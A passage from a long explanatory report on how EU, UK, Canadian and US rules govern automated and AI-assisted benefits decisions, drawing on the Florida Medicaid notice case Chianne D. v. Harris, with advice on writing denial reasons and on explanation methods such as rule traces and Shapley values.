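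The start date of Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is less certain. The article sits in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems, so a claimant could argue that it has applied since August 2, 2026. An agency could answer that the right depends on the system being high-risk, and that the rules for classifying systems start only in December 2027. The agency's reading seems more natural, but refusing an explanation on that basis would be unwise because the GDPR or national law may require one anyway.

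#### Which systems count as high-risk

The EU AI Act usually doesn't cover rules engines, because its preamble excludes software that only executes rules defined by people. The US memo M-25-21 has much the same gap.

Some AI on the Annex III list is also exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. The model that read Denise's timesheet did this, so its supplier could claim the exemption, but Denise could point out that the model's output decided her case.

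Risk scores do not qualify for this exception if they profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate someone's circumstances or behaviour. The Act always treats an Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk. Whether a tool that only picks files for investigation assesses "eligibility" is still open to dispute. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on classification. An agency should check its tools against the final version.

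#### Oversight and explanation

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. An interface that shows only "not met" and a button to confirm would be hard to defend under this article.

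Article 26 covers the deployer, here the benefits agency. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell claimants when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. Six months may be too short, because an appeal can easily last longer.

Neither article requires a person to approve each refusal. An agency could meet Article 14 by having staff supervise a system across thousands of cases and intervene when something looks wrong. Whether a person has to look at Denise's file depends on the GDPR, the authorising law and national procedure.

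Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It is most useful when a clerk has genuinely made the decision with the help of a score, because the GDPR's right to an explanation may not cover that case.

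The Omnibus changed two other rules that affect review. Organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The training duty for overseers in Article 26 is separate. The Omnibus also lets deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency could use such data to check whether its model wrongly flags disabled claimants more often than others.

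### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU. Its version, the UK GDPR, still has the title *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on February 5, 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions, as Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

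An organisation may now make most significant decisions by machine without first finding an exception, provided that it gives the person information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if the decision is significant and "solely" automated, which Article 22A defines as having "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

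The old restriction still applies to a large part of the benefits system. Under Article 22B, an agency can make a solely automated decision based even partly on special categories of data, which include health data, only if it has either explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law behind the decision. The Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to make decisions that fall to the minister responsible for benefits, so the department can cite a law. For a disability claim, it would still have to establish the public interest. These conditions don't apply to a refusal based only on income data.

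#### The test of meaningful involvement

The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires an organisation to consider how far it reached the decision by profiling. A clerk who confirms a risk score therefore needs to contribute more than one who reads the documents and draws a conclusion from them. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which arrangements do or do not count.

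*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by algorithms, reports criticism that the new rules are ambiguous and encourage token human involvement. Agencies have an incentive to provide it, because an agency that can describe a clerk's approval as meaningful owes the claimant none of the four safeguards. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* and *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, but neither judgment binds them, so a claimant cannot count on them to follow the European reading of "decision".

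The latest guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, is the draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, dated March 31, 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the ICO describes the new law as "a right of challenge with safeguards". The draft would define "decision" broadly, to cover any "conclusion or outcome", according to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*. That could bring an intermediate score within the rules even though *SCHUFA* does not bind British courts. Once the ICO finalises the draft, it plans to withdraw its earlier guidance and use the final version in a statutory code of practice.

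Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*, written for employers, explains that a human must have the authority to change the outcome and be able to influence it before it takes effect. If the same reasoning applies to benefits, an agency cannot use its appeal process as proof that a human took part in the original decision.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, found that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

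Under data protection law, Article 22C requires "information about decisions" without listing what it must include, but people can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Benefits law gives claimants a more direct way to get an explanation. For many decisions, they can ask within a month for a written statement of reasons, regardless of how much of the work a computer did.

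When officials investigate benefit fraud as a crime, they work under parallel rules in the Data Protection Act 2018, headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). These rules use the same test of meaningful human involvement.

### Canada

Canada's rule applies when an agency uses an automated system, whether or not the human involvement is genuine. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has bound federal departments since 2020 and was last amended on June 24, 2025. Mohammad Etemad, who runs a Canadian compliance company, writes in *SCITUS* (2026) that departments had until June 24, 2026 to bring systems that predate the amendment into line.

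#### Systems that only assist an officer

The directive applies to any automated system in live use that makes an administrative decision about someone or a related assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes systems that only help an officer who makes the final decision. Its examples include:

- estimating the probability of fraud;
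- summarising a client's information for an officer who decides eligibility;
- recommending that an officer approve or deny a benefit.

The directive also covers live pilots if their output contributes to decisions about real clients, so a department cannot avoid it by calling its system a trial. M-25-21, by contrast, exempts some pilots.

The directive covers rules-based systems that replace or assist judgement, but not software that only does calculations or applies clear statutory criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. The rules engine in Denise's Medicaid case would probably be exempt, so the directive leaves much the same gap as the American and European AI rules.

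Many benefits are outside the directive. It covers about 97 federal institutions but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the Canada Child Benefit. Provinces run social assistance under their own laws. Quebec requires public bodies to tell people about decisions made entirely by machine and, on request, to give the reasons and main factors. Ontario has passed a law on AI in its public sector, but Etemad notes that the regulations needed for its AI provisions have not yet been made.

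#### The four impact levels

Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This online questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level, which determines the department's duties.

| Level | Score | Impact | Explanation of a denial | Who makes the final decision |
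|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | General explanation published online | The system may decide |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Individual explanation sent to the client | The system may decide |
| III | 51–75% | High | Individual explanation sent to the client | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Individual explanation sent to the client | A human |

The difference between Levels II and III matters most for human review, because a human must make the final decision at Level III, while a Level II system can refuse people on its own. A department's own answers can move a system from Level III to Level II. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for reducing risk may deduct 15 percent from the system's risk score. For example, a benefits system that scored 90 out of 169 points,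 or 53 percent, would be at Level III. The deduction would lower its score to 76.5 points, or 45 percent, which is Level II.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. On questions about risk, this makes the system look safer. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, but experts from outside the project must review systems at Level II and above, which should catch some of these mistakes.

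Canada's explanation requirement is stricter than its European counterparts in one respect. From Level II upwards, the department must provide the explanation with the denial, without waiting for a request. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal for the 2025 revision, calls for the explanation to cover the principal factors behind the output and how officers used it. Such an explanation would have revealed the part that Denise's risk score played in her SNAP claim.

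At Levels III and IV, the same draft requires people to have a clearly defined role during the process, check the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and be able to override it. At Levels I and II, people take part in quality assurance and can override results, but do not have to look at each case.

#### Enforcement

Nour Mabkhout, a Montreal lawyer, argues in *Directive* (2026) that these duties are weaker in practice than they look. The directive is an internal government instrument. The Treasury Board can withhold money from a department that ignores it, but the directive gives a refused claimant no remedy. It requires departments to tell claimants about any existing appeal, so a person refused a Canada Pension Plan disability pension, for example, still has to use the normal route to the Social Security Tribunal.

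Mabkhout also points out that the directive requires a person to make the decision at the two highest levels but does not say how to reduce that person's automation bias. Compliance is difficult to judge from outside. The government's AI register lists more than 400 systems, but departments had published only 32 impact assessments by early 2026. Some registered systems are still in development and others make no decisions about people, so the gap does not mean that hundreds of systems are breaking the rules.

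### One case under each set of rules

Suppose a model scores a claim for an income-based benefit at 87 out of 100 for probable error. The office normally refuses claims that score above 80. A clerk sees the score and the recommendation, spends a minute on the file, and approves the refusal. Clerks there approve nearly all such recommendations.

If the office's clerk examined the evidence and reached an independent conclusion, the GDPR and British rules on solely automated decisions would probably no longer apply. The AI Act and Canada's directive would still apply, because both cover systems that assist a human. Whether the US federal memo applied would depend on how much weight the score carried.

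| Rules | Does the clerk's quick approval trigger them? | Would they still apply after a genuine review? | Explanation owed | What a human must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if the clerk draws strongly on the score | Probably not | On request, the procedure and principles actually applied to the claimant's data | Whatever the authorising law requires as a safeguard |
| EU AI Act, main duties from December 2, 2027 | Yes, if the score assesses eligibility | Yes | On request, the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Oversee the system, with the competence and authority to override it |
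| UK GDPR | Probably | No | Information about the decision and, on request, the logic involved | Intervene if the claimant asks, and consider her objections |
| Canada's directive, federal departments only | Yes | Yes | General and published at Level I; individual and sent with the denial at Levels II to IV | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV |
| US memo M-25-21, federal agencies only | Yes, if the score is a principal basis for the refusal | Yes, if the score is still a principal basis | None under the memo itself | Oversee the system, and offer timely review and an appeal "when appropriate" |

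## Writing the reason for a denial

Nearly all of these rules let the agency choose how to word the reason. A good reason lets the claimant understand from the notice alone what the agency decided, whom the decision covers, and which facts and rule the agency used. She can then judge whether the decision is wrong. Denise's letter stated the decision and named the rule but included none of the facts.

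In January 2026, a federal court in Florida applied much the same test to the state's Medicaid notices in *Chianne D. v. Harris*. The state used a rules engine on a mainframe dating from 1991, not machine learning, to decide who qualified, and it explained the decisions with stock sentences drawn from reason codes.

### How reason codes produced Florida's notices

Florida's Department of Children and Families (DCF) decides who gets Medicaid. When a pandemic ban on removing people from the program ended, DCF rechecked more than four million people between April 2023 and March 2024. It cut off 497,918 people for excess income and had not reinstated them by the end of that period. Two mothers and three children sued on behalf of people in this position, arguing that DCF's notices violated due process.

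The Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) describes how a decision became a letter. A caseworker checked the data, and the software compared the household's income with the limit. If the income was too high, the caseworker pressed Enter and the software tested the person for the Medically Needy program, which covers people only in months when their medical bills pass a set amount. While producing that second result, the software deleted the first one, including the income limit and the reason code for excess income. The caseworker then had to close the Medicaid case and type in a reason code again.

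DCF had about 576 reason codes for Medicaid and used 86 of them to tell people they were ineligible. Caseworkers could assign up to three codes to a case but could not change the wording. They got little training in what the codes meant and did not review notices before DCF sent them. DCF's target for each caseworker was 400 to 600 cases a month. At 600, a full-time caseworker has about 16 minutes per case. Tonyaleah Veltkamp, a senior DCF official, testified that staff tended to enter the codes they were used to.

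DCF allowed caseworkers to use several codes for income terminations. Only one of the five main ones gave income as the reason.

| Code | Stock sentence until December 2023 | Problem when income was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| 241 | "Your household income is too high to qualify for this program" | True, but without figures |
| 227 | Household members "remain eligible for Medicaid under a different Medicaid coverage group" | Suggests that coverage continues |
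| 249 | "You are receiving the same type of assistance from another program" | False, because Medically Needy offers much less than full Medicaid |
| 290 | "Eligibility requirements not met" | Does not name the requirement |
| 374 | "No household members are eligible for this program" | Repeats the decision |

DCF reworded the last four in December 2023. The new versions of 290 and 374 gave the reason as "income and/or a change in your household circumstances". A lawyer asked Veltkamp how someone who received code 374 could tell which requirement they no longer met, and Veltkamp replied that the person wouldn't be able to know. The legal citations were also unhelpful. Code 249 could print a Florida statute on cash assistance, and some notices had a row of X's in place of the citation.

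Chianne D.'s notice of April 2023 was eleven pages long. It had eight sections on health coverage, four headed "Medically Needy" and two headed "Medicaid", and did not show which person or category DCF had tested in each. Her baby son was listed as ineligible on one page and eligible on another. The sentence ending coverage for Chianne and her young daughter, who has cystic fibrosis, was on page eight, with code 249 as the reason.

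She worked out that their coverage was ending and that DCF thought the family earned too much, but she had no way to find the mistake in her own case. Florida covers new mothers for twelve months after a pregnancy, regardless of income, but a recurring software fault had closed her coverage after two months and moved her into a category with an income limit. The notice did not mention the move. DCF learned of the error from the lawsuit and restored her coverage in September 2023, backdated to June.

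### Why the call centre did not cure the notices

Florida argued that people could phone for an explanation. In April 2024, callers asked for a live agent about 1.38 million times. The system blocked 744,000 of these calls, or 54 percent, with a message to try again later, and then disconnected them. Only 444,319, or 32 percent, got through. Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026) describe the 54 percent in *Case Explainer* as a share of all calls received, but it excludes the roughly 594,000 calls that the automated menu handled. They work for the National Health Law Program, which helped bring the case.

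Callers who did get through could not rely on the answers. Lily Mezquita was seven months pregnant when DCF ended her coverage. An agent miscalculated her income limit twice and didn't know the rule that protects pregnant women from losing Medicaid when their income rises. Even a well-trained agent had to rebuild the limit from a table, because the software had deleted the original calculation.

More staff would have solved only part of the problem. The court held that a state cannot meet its duty by leaving people to get the reasons themselves. Callers also have to know what to ask. Chianne D. went through her notice with an agent almost line by line, but no agent ever mentioned that her category had changed.

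### What the court ordered

The court held that recipients must get reasons detailed enough for them to assess whether the decision is accurate. According to Avery and colleagues' summary of the order, each notice must state the decision, identify the people it covers, and give detailed reasons. When benefits are terminated because of income, those reasons must include five facts. Each of these facts could have exposed an error described in the trial evidence.

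| Required fact | Error it could have exposed |
|---|---|
| Household size | DCF counted six people instead of eight for A.V., a small child, and so applied a monthly limit of $4,868 instead of $6,110 |
| Countable income | DCF used outside wage data for Kimber Taylor, who had reported no pay because she was on unpaid maternity leave |
| Eligibility category | DCF applied an income limit to Taylor's newborn son, who was entitled to a year's coverage regardless of income |
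| Any change of category | The software took Chianne D. out of postpartum coverage ten months early |
| Income limit | DCF counted $5,776 a month for Mezquita's household, $36 over the $5,740 limit; with her pay stubs the figure was $5,329 |

A.V.'s case shows why a notice needs all of these facts together. DCF had counted $6,457 in monthly earnings for her family, which was over even the correct limit. Her parents had reported $4,727, which was under both limits. If the notice had given only the household size, her parents could have corrected that and still lost.

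The court barred DCF from ending anyone's family Medicaid on income grounds until it fixed the notices. It also gave the state 60 days to send a proper notice to everyone it had cut off for income since March 31, 2023 and not reinstated. These people could then appeal and seek coverage while they waited, but the court did not find that they had been eligible. It declined to reinstate the whole class automatically, which DCF estimated would cost $155 million a month, including the federal share.

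### Florida's arguments and the court's answers

Florida's main defence was that the notices already contained the essentials: the date when Medicaid would end, a sentence about income in the Medically Needy section, and directions for getting more information. The court answered that recipients could not know which sentences to believe and which to ignore. William Roberts, a Medicaid policy specialist at DCF, needed an internal screen that recipients never see to learn why the agency had found A.V. ineligible, because he could not tell from her notice, her online account or the DCF website.

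The state also argued that the public is presumed to know the law, according to the Florida Health Justice Project, the other organisation that brought the case. But Florida's administrative code still gave new mothers two months of coverage instead of twelve. Even if the code had been accurate, A.V.'s mother could not have learned from it that DCF had counted six people.

The court also said that a person cannot know whether she has grounds to object until she sees the reasons. It was responding to the argument that a vague notice does no harm to someone who really is ineligible. The court's response seems right, and it applies equally to Denise.

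The court found a significant risk of error throughout the process, although Florida had dismissed the errors as four cases out of four million. Appeal figures support the court's finding. Between April 2023 and May 1, 2024, people requested 11,134 Medicaid hearings. Claimants withdrew 5,415 of these requests after a reported change to their case, and hearing officers granted another 69 in full or in part, so nearly half of the requests led to some change. That rate covers only people who appealed, and it includes all kinds of Medicaid decisions, so it is not the error rate for everyone whose coverage ended.

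The state's most practical objection was cost. Its contractor, Deloitte, estimated that printing the income and the income limit would take over 12,000 hours of programming, nearly a full year's allowance for enhancements under its contract. Much of that work was to save data that the software deleted. The court noted that household size, countable income and the person's previous category were still stored elsewhere in the system and would be easier to print. DCF had never asked Deloitte to price that option. The court also refused to accept the expense of compliance as a reason to let the state keep violating people's rights.

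An agency buying software today can avoid most of this expense. Its contract should require the system to save the facts, limit and rule used in each failed test when it makes the decision.

### The appeal to the Eleventh Circuit

Florida appealed on February 5, 2026. The state's *Defendants’ Time-Sensitive Motion to Stay Pending Appeal* (2026) asked the trial court to suspend the order, citing the "technical and administrative demands of compliance". The *Plaintiffs’ Response to Defendants’ Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2026) argued that cost alone did not justify a stay.

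On March 4 the state's lawyers took the request to the Eleventh Circuit appeals court (Bardos, Moore and Lukis (2026), in *Appellants’ Time-Sensitive Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal*). The court refused it on April 1 in a single sentence, without giving reasons (Eleventh Circuit (2026), in *Order of the Court*). The refusal kept the trial court's order in force but did not settle whether the ruling was correct. Florida then had until May 1 to reinstate people without coverage or send them corrected notices, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026).

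The state's lawyers set out their full case in *Appellants’ Opening Brief* on April 17 (Bardos, Moore and Lukis, 2026). Anyone relying on the ruling should check what the Eleventh Circuit has done since then. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and it covers only income-based terminations of Medicaid for families, children and pregnant women. Its reasoning could still apply more widely, because it rests on the Constitution rather than a Medicaid-specific rule.

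### Rewriting "your income is too high"

Ray Ortiz, a fictional colleague of Denise, has Medicaid as a single adult. The garden centre pays him $620 every two weeks. In October 2026 a caseworker enters this as weekly pay, a kind of mistake that the Florida court described. The software calculates his monthly income as $2,687 ($620 × 52 ÷ 12), but the correct figure is $1,343 ($620 × 26 ÷ 12). The limit for a single adult is $1,835 a month ($22,025 a year), so he should keep his coverage.

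Under a system like Florida's, he would read "Your household income is too high to qualify for this program." The agency can repair that sentence in four steps:

1. **Name the person, the decision and the date.** "Ray Ortiz: your Medicaid will end on November 30, 2026." Ray knows what is happening but has nothing to dispute.
2. **Put the agency's figure beside the limit.** "We counted $2,687 a month. The limit for you is $1,835." He can see that the figure is too high, though he may suppose that the agency counts income in some way he doesn't understand.
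3. **Show where the figure came from.** "We counted $620 as your pay for one week." Now the mistake is obvious to him.
4. **Add the household size and category.** If Ray supported a child or had a disability, this line would tell him that the agency might have used the wrong limit.

The finished text could read:

> **Ray Ortiz, your Medicaid will end on November 30, 2026.** We counted your income as $2,687 a month before taxes, and the limit for you is $1,835. You sent us pay stubs for $620, dated October 2 and October 16, and we counted $620 as your pay for one week. We counted one person in your household and used the limit for adults aged 19 to 64, the same group you were in before. If something is wrong, you can call 555-0142 or send us proof. You can also ask for a hearing within 90 days. If you ask by November 30, you can keep your Medicaid while you wait for the decision. The rules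 we used are 42 CFR 435.119 (who qualifies) and 435.603 (how we count income).

### When the reason is a missing document

A procedural denial is a refusal because the claimant missed a step, such as sending a document. The agency has not found that she fails the programme's conditions, and the notice should make that clear. In Denise's SNAP case, "failure to provide verification" did not tell her which document was missing, although she had sent some of what the worker asked for. A better version would be:

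> We denied your SNAP application because we did not get a letter from the garden centre about your work hours. We asked for it on September 8 and needed it by September 18. We did get your pay stubs on September 14. We have not decided whether your income is too high.

The rewritten notice could change the outcome, because it lets Denise or a legal aid lawyer see that the agency may have broken a federal rule. Under SNAP regulations (7 CFR 273.2), an agency cannot find a household ineligible because someone outside the household, such as Denise's manager, fails to cooperate with a request for verification.

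Listing the documents that did arrive can also reveal the agency's mistakes. DCF had Mezquita's June pay stubs when it ended her coverage, but used a higher income figure that nobody could later explain. A list would also show if the agency has lost a document or attached it to the wrong case.

The original request for proof has to be equally specific. Chianne D. had to phone DCF to find out what proof it wanted that her husband had lost his job. A request should name the document, the period it must cover, the deadline and an acceptable substitute, such as a work schedule if an employer will not write a letter.

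### When a formula cuts care hours

Suppose a formula cuts a disabled man's home care from 46 hours a week to 32, and the notice reads "Your hours have changed based on your assessment." He needs to know which answers changed and how much each one mattered. If the formula simply adds up hours for each task, the agency can write:

> Your home care will go down from 46 hours a week to 32 on May 1. Last year we recorded that you need someone to lift you out of bed, which gave you 14 hours. On March 3 our assessor recorded that you can get up by yourself, which gives you 0 hours. Your other answers did not change your hours.

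When a denial states the assessor's finding, the claimant can challenge it with a letter from his doctor or a statement from his carer. Without a stated reason, he would have to prove his whole disability again and hope to address the point that led to the denial.

Many formulas sort people into groups instead of adding hours, so one answer can move someone into a different group. When that happens, the notice should identify the answer and give the result a different answer would have produced: "If we had recorded that you need lifting, you would get 46 hours." If several answers together caused the cut, the agency should list them all.

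Sometimes the man's answers are the same as last year's but the agency has changed the formula. The agency must tell him so in the notice, for the same reason that the Florida court required an explanation of any change of category. Otherwise he will spend his appeal proving needs that nobody disputes. He also needs access to the formula to prepare an appeal that challenges it.

### Order, reading level and translation

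A notice should state the decision first, then the reason, the facts behind it, what the claimant can do, and the legal citation. If a notice covers a family, the first page should have one line for each person with the result and the date. DCF combined several programmes in one notice to avoid confusing people with multiple letters, but it organised that notice around its software's internal tests.

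Standard text should go near the end of the notice, and it must be accurate. Until October 2023, the footer on DCF's notices warned that anyone who lost a hearing would have to repay the benefits they received while waiting for it, but DCF did not have that policy for Medicaid. Kimber Taylor read the warning and decided not to request a hearing, although DCF had ended her coverage by mistake.

Agencies often check a notice with a readability formula. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a common one, is

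0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Florida's sentence for code 241 has 11 words and 16 syllables, which gives it a reading grade level of 5.9. It would pass a sixth-grade limit, but it gives the reader no facts to check. Mezquita, who has a master's degree, had no idea what code 249 meant. A readability score measures the length of sentences and words, so a false or empty reason can still pass.

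Programme names need particular care. Chianne D. thought "medically needy" meant that her daughter needed extra medical help. She would have learned far more from "You will get help only in months when your medical bills reach $3,000", with her actual figure in place of this invented one.

A literal translation of "medically needy" would carry the same misunderstanding into Spanish or Haitian Creole, so it is safer to translate the explanation of what the programme does. Agencies can have a professional translate a set of sentences once and let the software fill in the names, dates and amounts. They should write out the month, since many readers would take 10/02 as February 10. DCF's past case reviews checked whether each notice had gone out in the right language but not whether it had the right reason code, so a notice with a false reason could pass review.

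### Whether to mention AI

The statement "We used artificial intelligence in your case" helps the claimant little, even where the law requires something like it. It becomes useful when the agency adds what the system did with a particular fact. Denise's notice could include: "A computer program read your timesheet as showing 15 volunteer hours. Please check this number." She would then know where the mistake might be. If a language model also drafts the reason, someone has to make sure that the draft matches the decision.

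The source of a fact matters whether or not the agency used AI. The sentence "We used wage records instead of the amount you reported" would have shown Kimber Taylor what to dispute.

A risk score is harder to disclose, because agencies worry about helping people evade fraud checks. In the notice, the agency can disclose that a score led to a check without explaining how it calculates the score. For Denise's SNAP application, the notice could read: "A computer program chose your application for extra checks, so we asked for a letter from your employer. This does not mean you did anything wrong." Without the second sentence, an honest claimant may feel accused and give up. Both sentences belong after the main reason for the denial, since a score is not a legal ground for refusing anyone.

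### Are fuller notices harder to read?

More detail can bury the decision, and some claimants read with difficulty or open the letter in a crisis. But Florida's eleven-page notice still left out Chianne D.'s income, household size and income limit. DCF expanded the wording of code 249 from 11 words to 44 without adding any facts about the recipient. Ray's notice gives the decision, the reasons and the next steps in fewer than 130 words. A real notice would need more information about hearings, which can go on a second page.

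The objection is stronger for large households. A notice that gives five facts for each of four people contains 20 facts, and relatives can have different household sizes and limits under Medicaid rules. The agency can print shared facts once and give each person a short section, but the notice will still be longer than a stock sentence. Extra figures can also lead people to suspect errors where there are none. Someone who compares the agency's figure with her take-home pay may think the agency is wrong, which is why Ray's notice includes the words "before taxes".

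According to the Florida court's findings, DCF added instructions to the footer of its notices in April 2024 on how to ask for a faster appeal in an urgent medical case. Requests for these appeals rose from perhaps one or two a month to as many as ten a week. Other changes around that time may have contributed, and the findings include no experiment in which some people received the old notice and others a clearer one. Still, the increase suggests that people will act on a specific instruction even in small print, and an agency improving its notices should expect more appeals.

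### Testing whether claimants can find the error

An agency can first test a notice on its own staff by giving it to experienced caseworkers without the case file and asking them why the person lost the benefit. If they cannot answer, as Roberts could not in A.V.'s case, the notice is not ready to show to claimants.

The next test needs people who have used the programme, including some who read poorly and some who will receive a translation. Each participant gets a short description of a fictional household and its pay, and a notice about that household. Half the notices contain a planted error, such as a missing child, weekly pay counted wrongly, or a document that the agency overlooked. The tester asks what the agency decided, whom the decision affects, whether anything is wrong, and what the participant would do next.

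Asking people whether they understood the notice is a weaker test, because Chianne D. understood the decision but still could not find the error in her case.

The test includes correct notices to identify people who object to everything. Suppose 10 of 40 people find a planted error in the stock version, and 28 of another 40 find it in the rewritten version. The success rate rises from 25 to 70 percent, an improvement of 45 percentage points with a margin of error of about 20. That is good evidence for the new version, provided that readers don't also report many more errors in the correct notices. A test of this size would miss a small improvement. The agency should also look at each type of error separately, because readers may easily spot a wrong wage but overlook a wrong category.

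After launch, staff should draw a random sample of real notices every month and compare each reason with the case file. In June 2023 DCF sent caseworkers a memo about error-prone reason codes. Veltkamp knew of no later check on whether the caseworkers had followed it.

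## Making the explanation true to the decision

A specific, readable notice can still give the wrong reason. Florida's caseworkers picked a reason code after the software had rejected someone, so nothing ensured that the reason printed on the notice matched the calculation. Newer systems have the same flaw whenever one component decides and another writes the explanation. Whether an explanation reflects how the decision was made depends on how the system generates its reasons.

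### A trace of the rules

A rules engine can keep a rule trace, which records each rule it tested, the fact it used and the result. For Denise's Medicaid application, the trace might include these lines:

| Rule tested | Fact used | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80 hours of activities in July | 60 + 15 = 75 | Pay stub; timesheet read by a language model | Not met |
| Income of at least $580 in July | $540 | Payroll data | Not met |
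| At least half-time study | None found | College enrolment data | Not met |
| Exempt as medically frail | None found | Medicaid claims | Not met |

If the engine writes these lines as it decides, they are true to the decision because each one is a step in the calculation. A trace rebuilt months later is less reliable, since the rules or the data may have changed. The engine should also record in the trace which version of the rules it used.

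Denials need longer traces than approvals. Denise meets the work requirement if any one of these lines is "met", so one line would be enough to explain a pass. A failure is correct only if every line is correct, and the last one looks doubtful because Denise has no Medicaid bills yet and the engine treated the missing data as a "no".

A trace does not guarantee that the facts or the rules are right. This one accurately records the misread 15, and it would just as accurately record the result of a miscoded 80-hour rule. Publishing eligibility rules as shared code makes coding errors easier to find. The benefits listed in *Benefit Eligibility Rules* (2022) include less ambiguity in turning policy into code and better feedback between policymakers and developers. The code still needs testing, as do the public websites that predict whether a household qualifies. Escher and Banovic (2024) developed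 a method for auditing those websites in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*.

A system that learns from past decisions has no written rules to trace. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that one state agency says its AI "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". Even if such a system is usually right, the agency cannot identify the rule behind a particular decision unless the system can write out its rules for someone to check.

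### A score simple enough to read

Risk scores do not apply eligibility rules, so they need a different kind of explanation. The easiest to explain is a score with a short formula, such as this invented one:

score = 2 × missing documents + 0.01 × income mismatch in dollars

The office flags any case that scores 10 or more. Suppose it used this formula on Denise's SNAP application. Two documents are missing from her file. She reported $540 for July, but the state's latest wage records show $1,240 for May, the garden centre's busy season. The mismatch is $700, so her score is 4 + 7 = 11, and the office flags her case.

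Denise or her lawyer can check this by hand and see that the mismatch comes from comparing two different months. The formula is both the model and its explanation, so the two always match. Short decision trees and lists of if-then rules have the same advantage, but a formula with 300 factors would be as hard to follow as any other complex model.

Agencies and vendors often prefer complex models because they can be more accurate. An agency can test this on its own cases by building a complex model and a simple one from the same past data and comparing how many errors each finds. If the complex model finds 310 errors per 1,000 reviews and the simple one finds 300, few agencies should give up an exact explanation to find the ten extra errors.

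### Dividing the score among its factors

When a model is too complex to read, vendors usually offer feature attribution, which divides a score among the factors that went into it. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The contribution of factor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

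where the sum runs over every group *S* of factors that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of factors in the group, and *n* is the total number of factors. The term v(S) is the score when the method uses the claimant's own values for the factors in *S* and reference values for the rest. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when factor *i* joins the group. The first bracket weights the groups so that the result is an average over every possible order of adding the factors.

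Suppose the reference is the average case, with 0.5 missing documents and a $200 mismatch. Its score is 1 + 2 = 3. Starting from there, the method can put in Denise's values in two orders:

| Order | Score at each step | Documents add | Mismatch adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents first | 3 → 6 → 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Mismatch first | 3 → 8 → 11 | 3 | 5 |

The contributions are 3 and 5, and they add up to the 8 points that separate Denise from the average case. Both orders give the same contributions because the formula only adds. In a model where one factor changes the effect of another, the two orders would give different contributions, and the method would average them.

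Shapley values come with a mathematical guarantee, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out. They are the only contributions that meet four conditions:

- The contributions add up to the whole difference from the reference.
- Interchangeable factors get equal shares.
- A factor that never affects the score gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

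An exact calculation has to consider every combination of factors, and 20 factors produce more than a million combinations. Fast exact methods exist for models built from decision trees. For other models, the software usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

A factor's contribution to a score can differ from how much the score would change if the claimant fixed that factor. Missing documents contributed 3 points to Denise's score, but sending both would lower it by 4, because the contribution is measured against a reference case that was missing half a document. Sarpong and Commey found published research that treated the two amounts as the same, so caseworkers and claimants will probably make this mistake too.

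### The smallest change that would have avoided the flag

Finding a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, is an optimisation problem:

minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ in A, subject to s(x′) < 10

Here *x* stands for Denise's facts, *x′* for an altered version of them, and *s* for the score. The function *c* measures the size of the change, and *A* is the set of changes allowed in the explanation.

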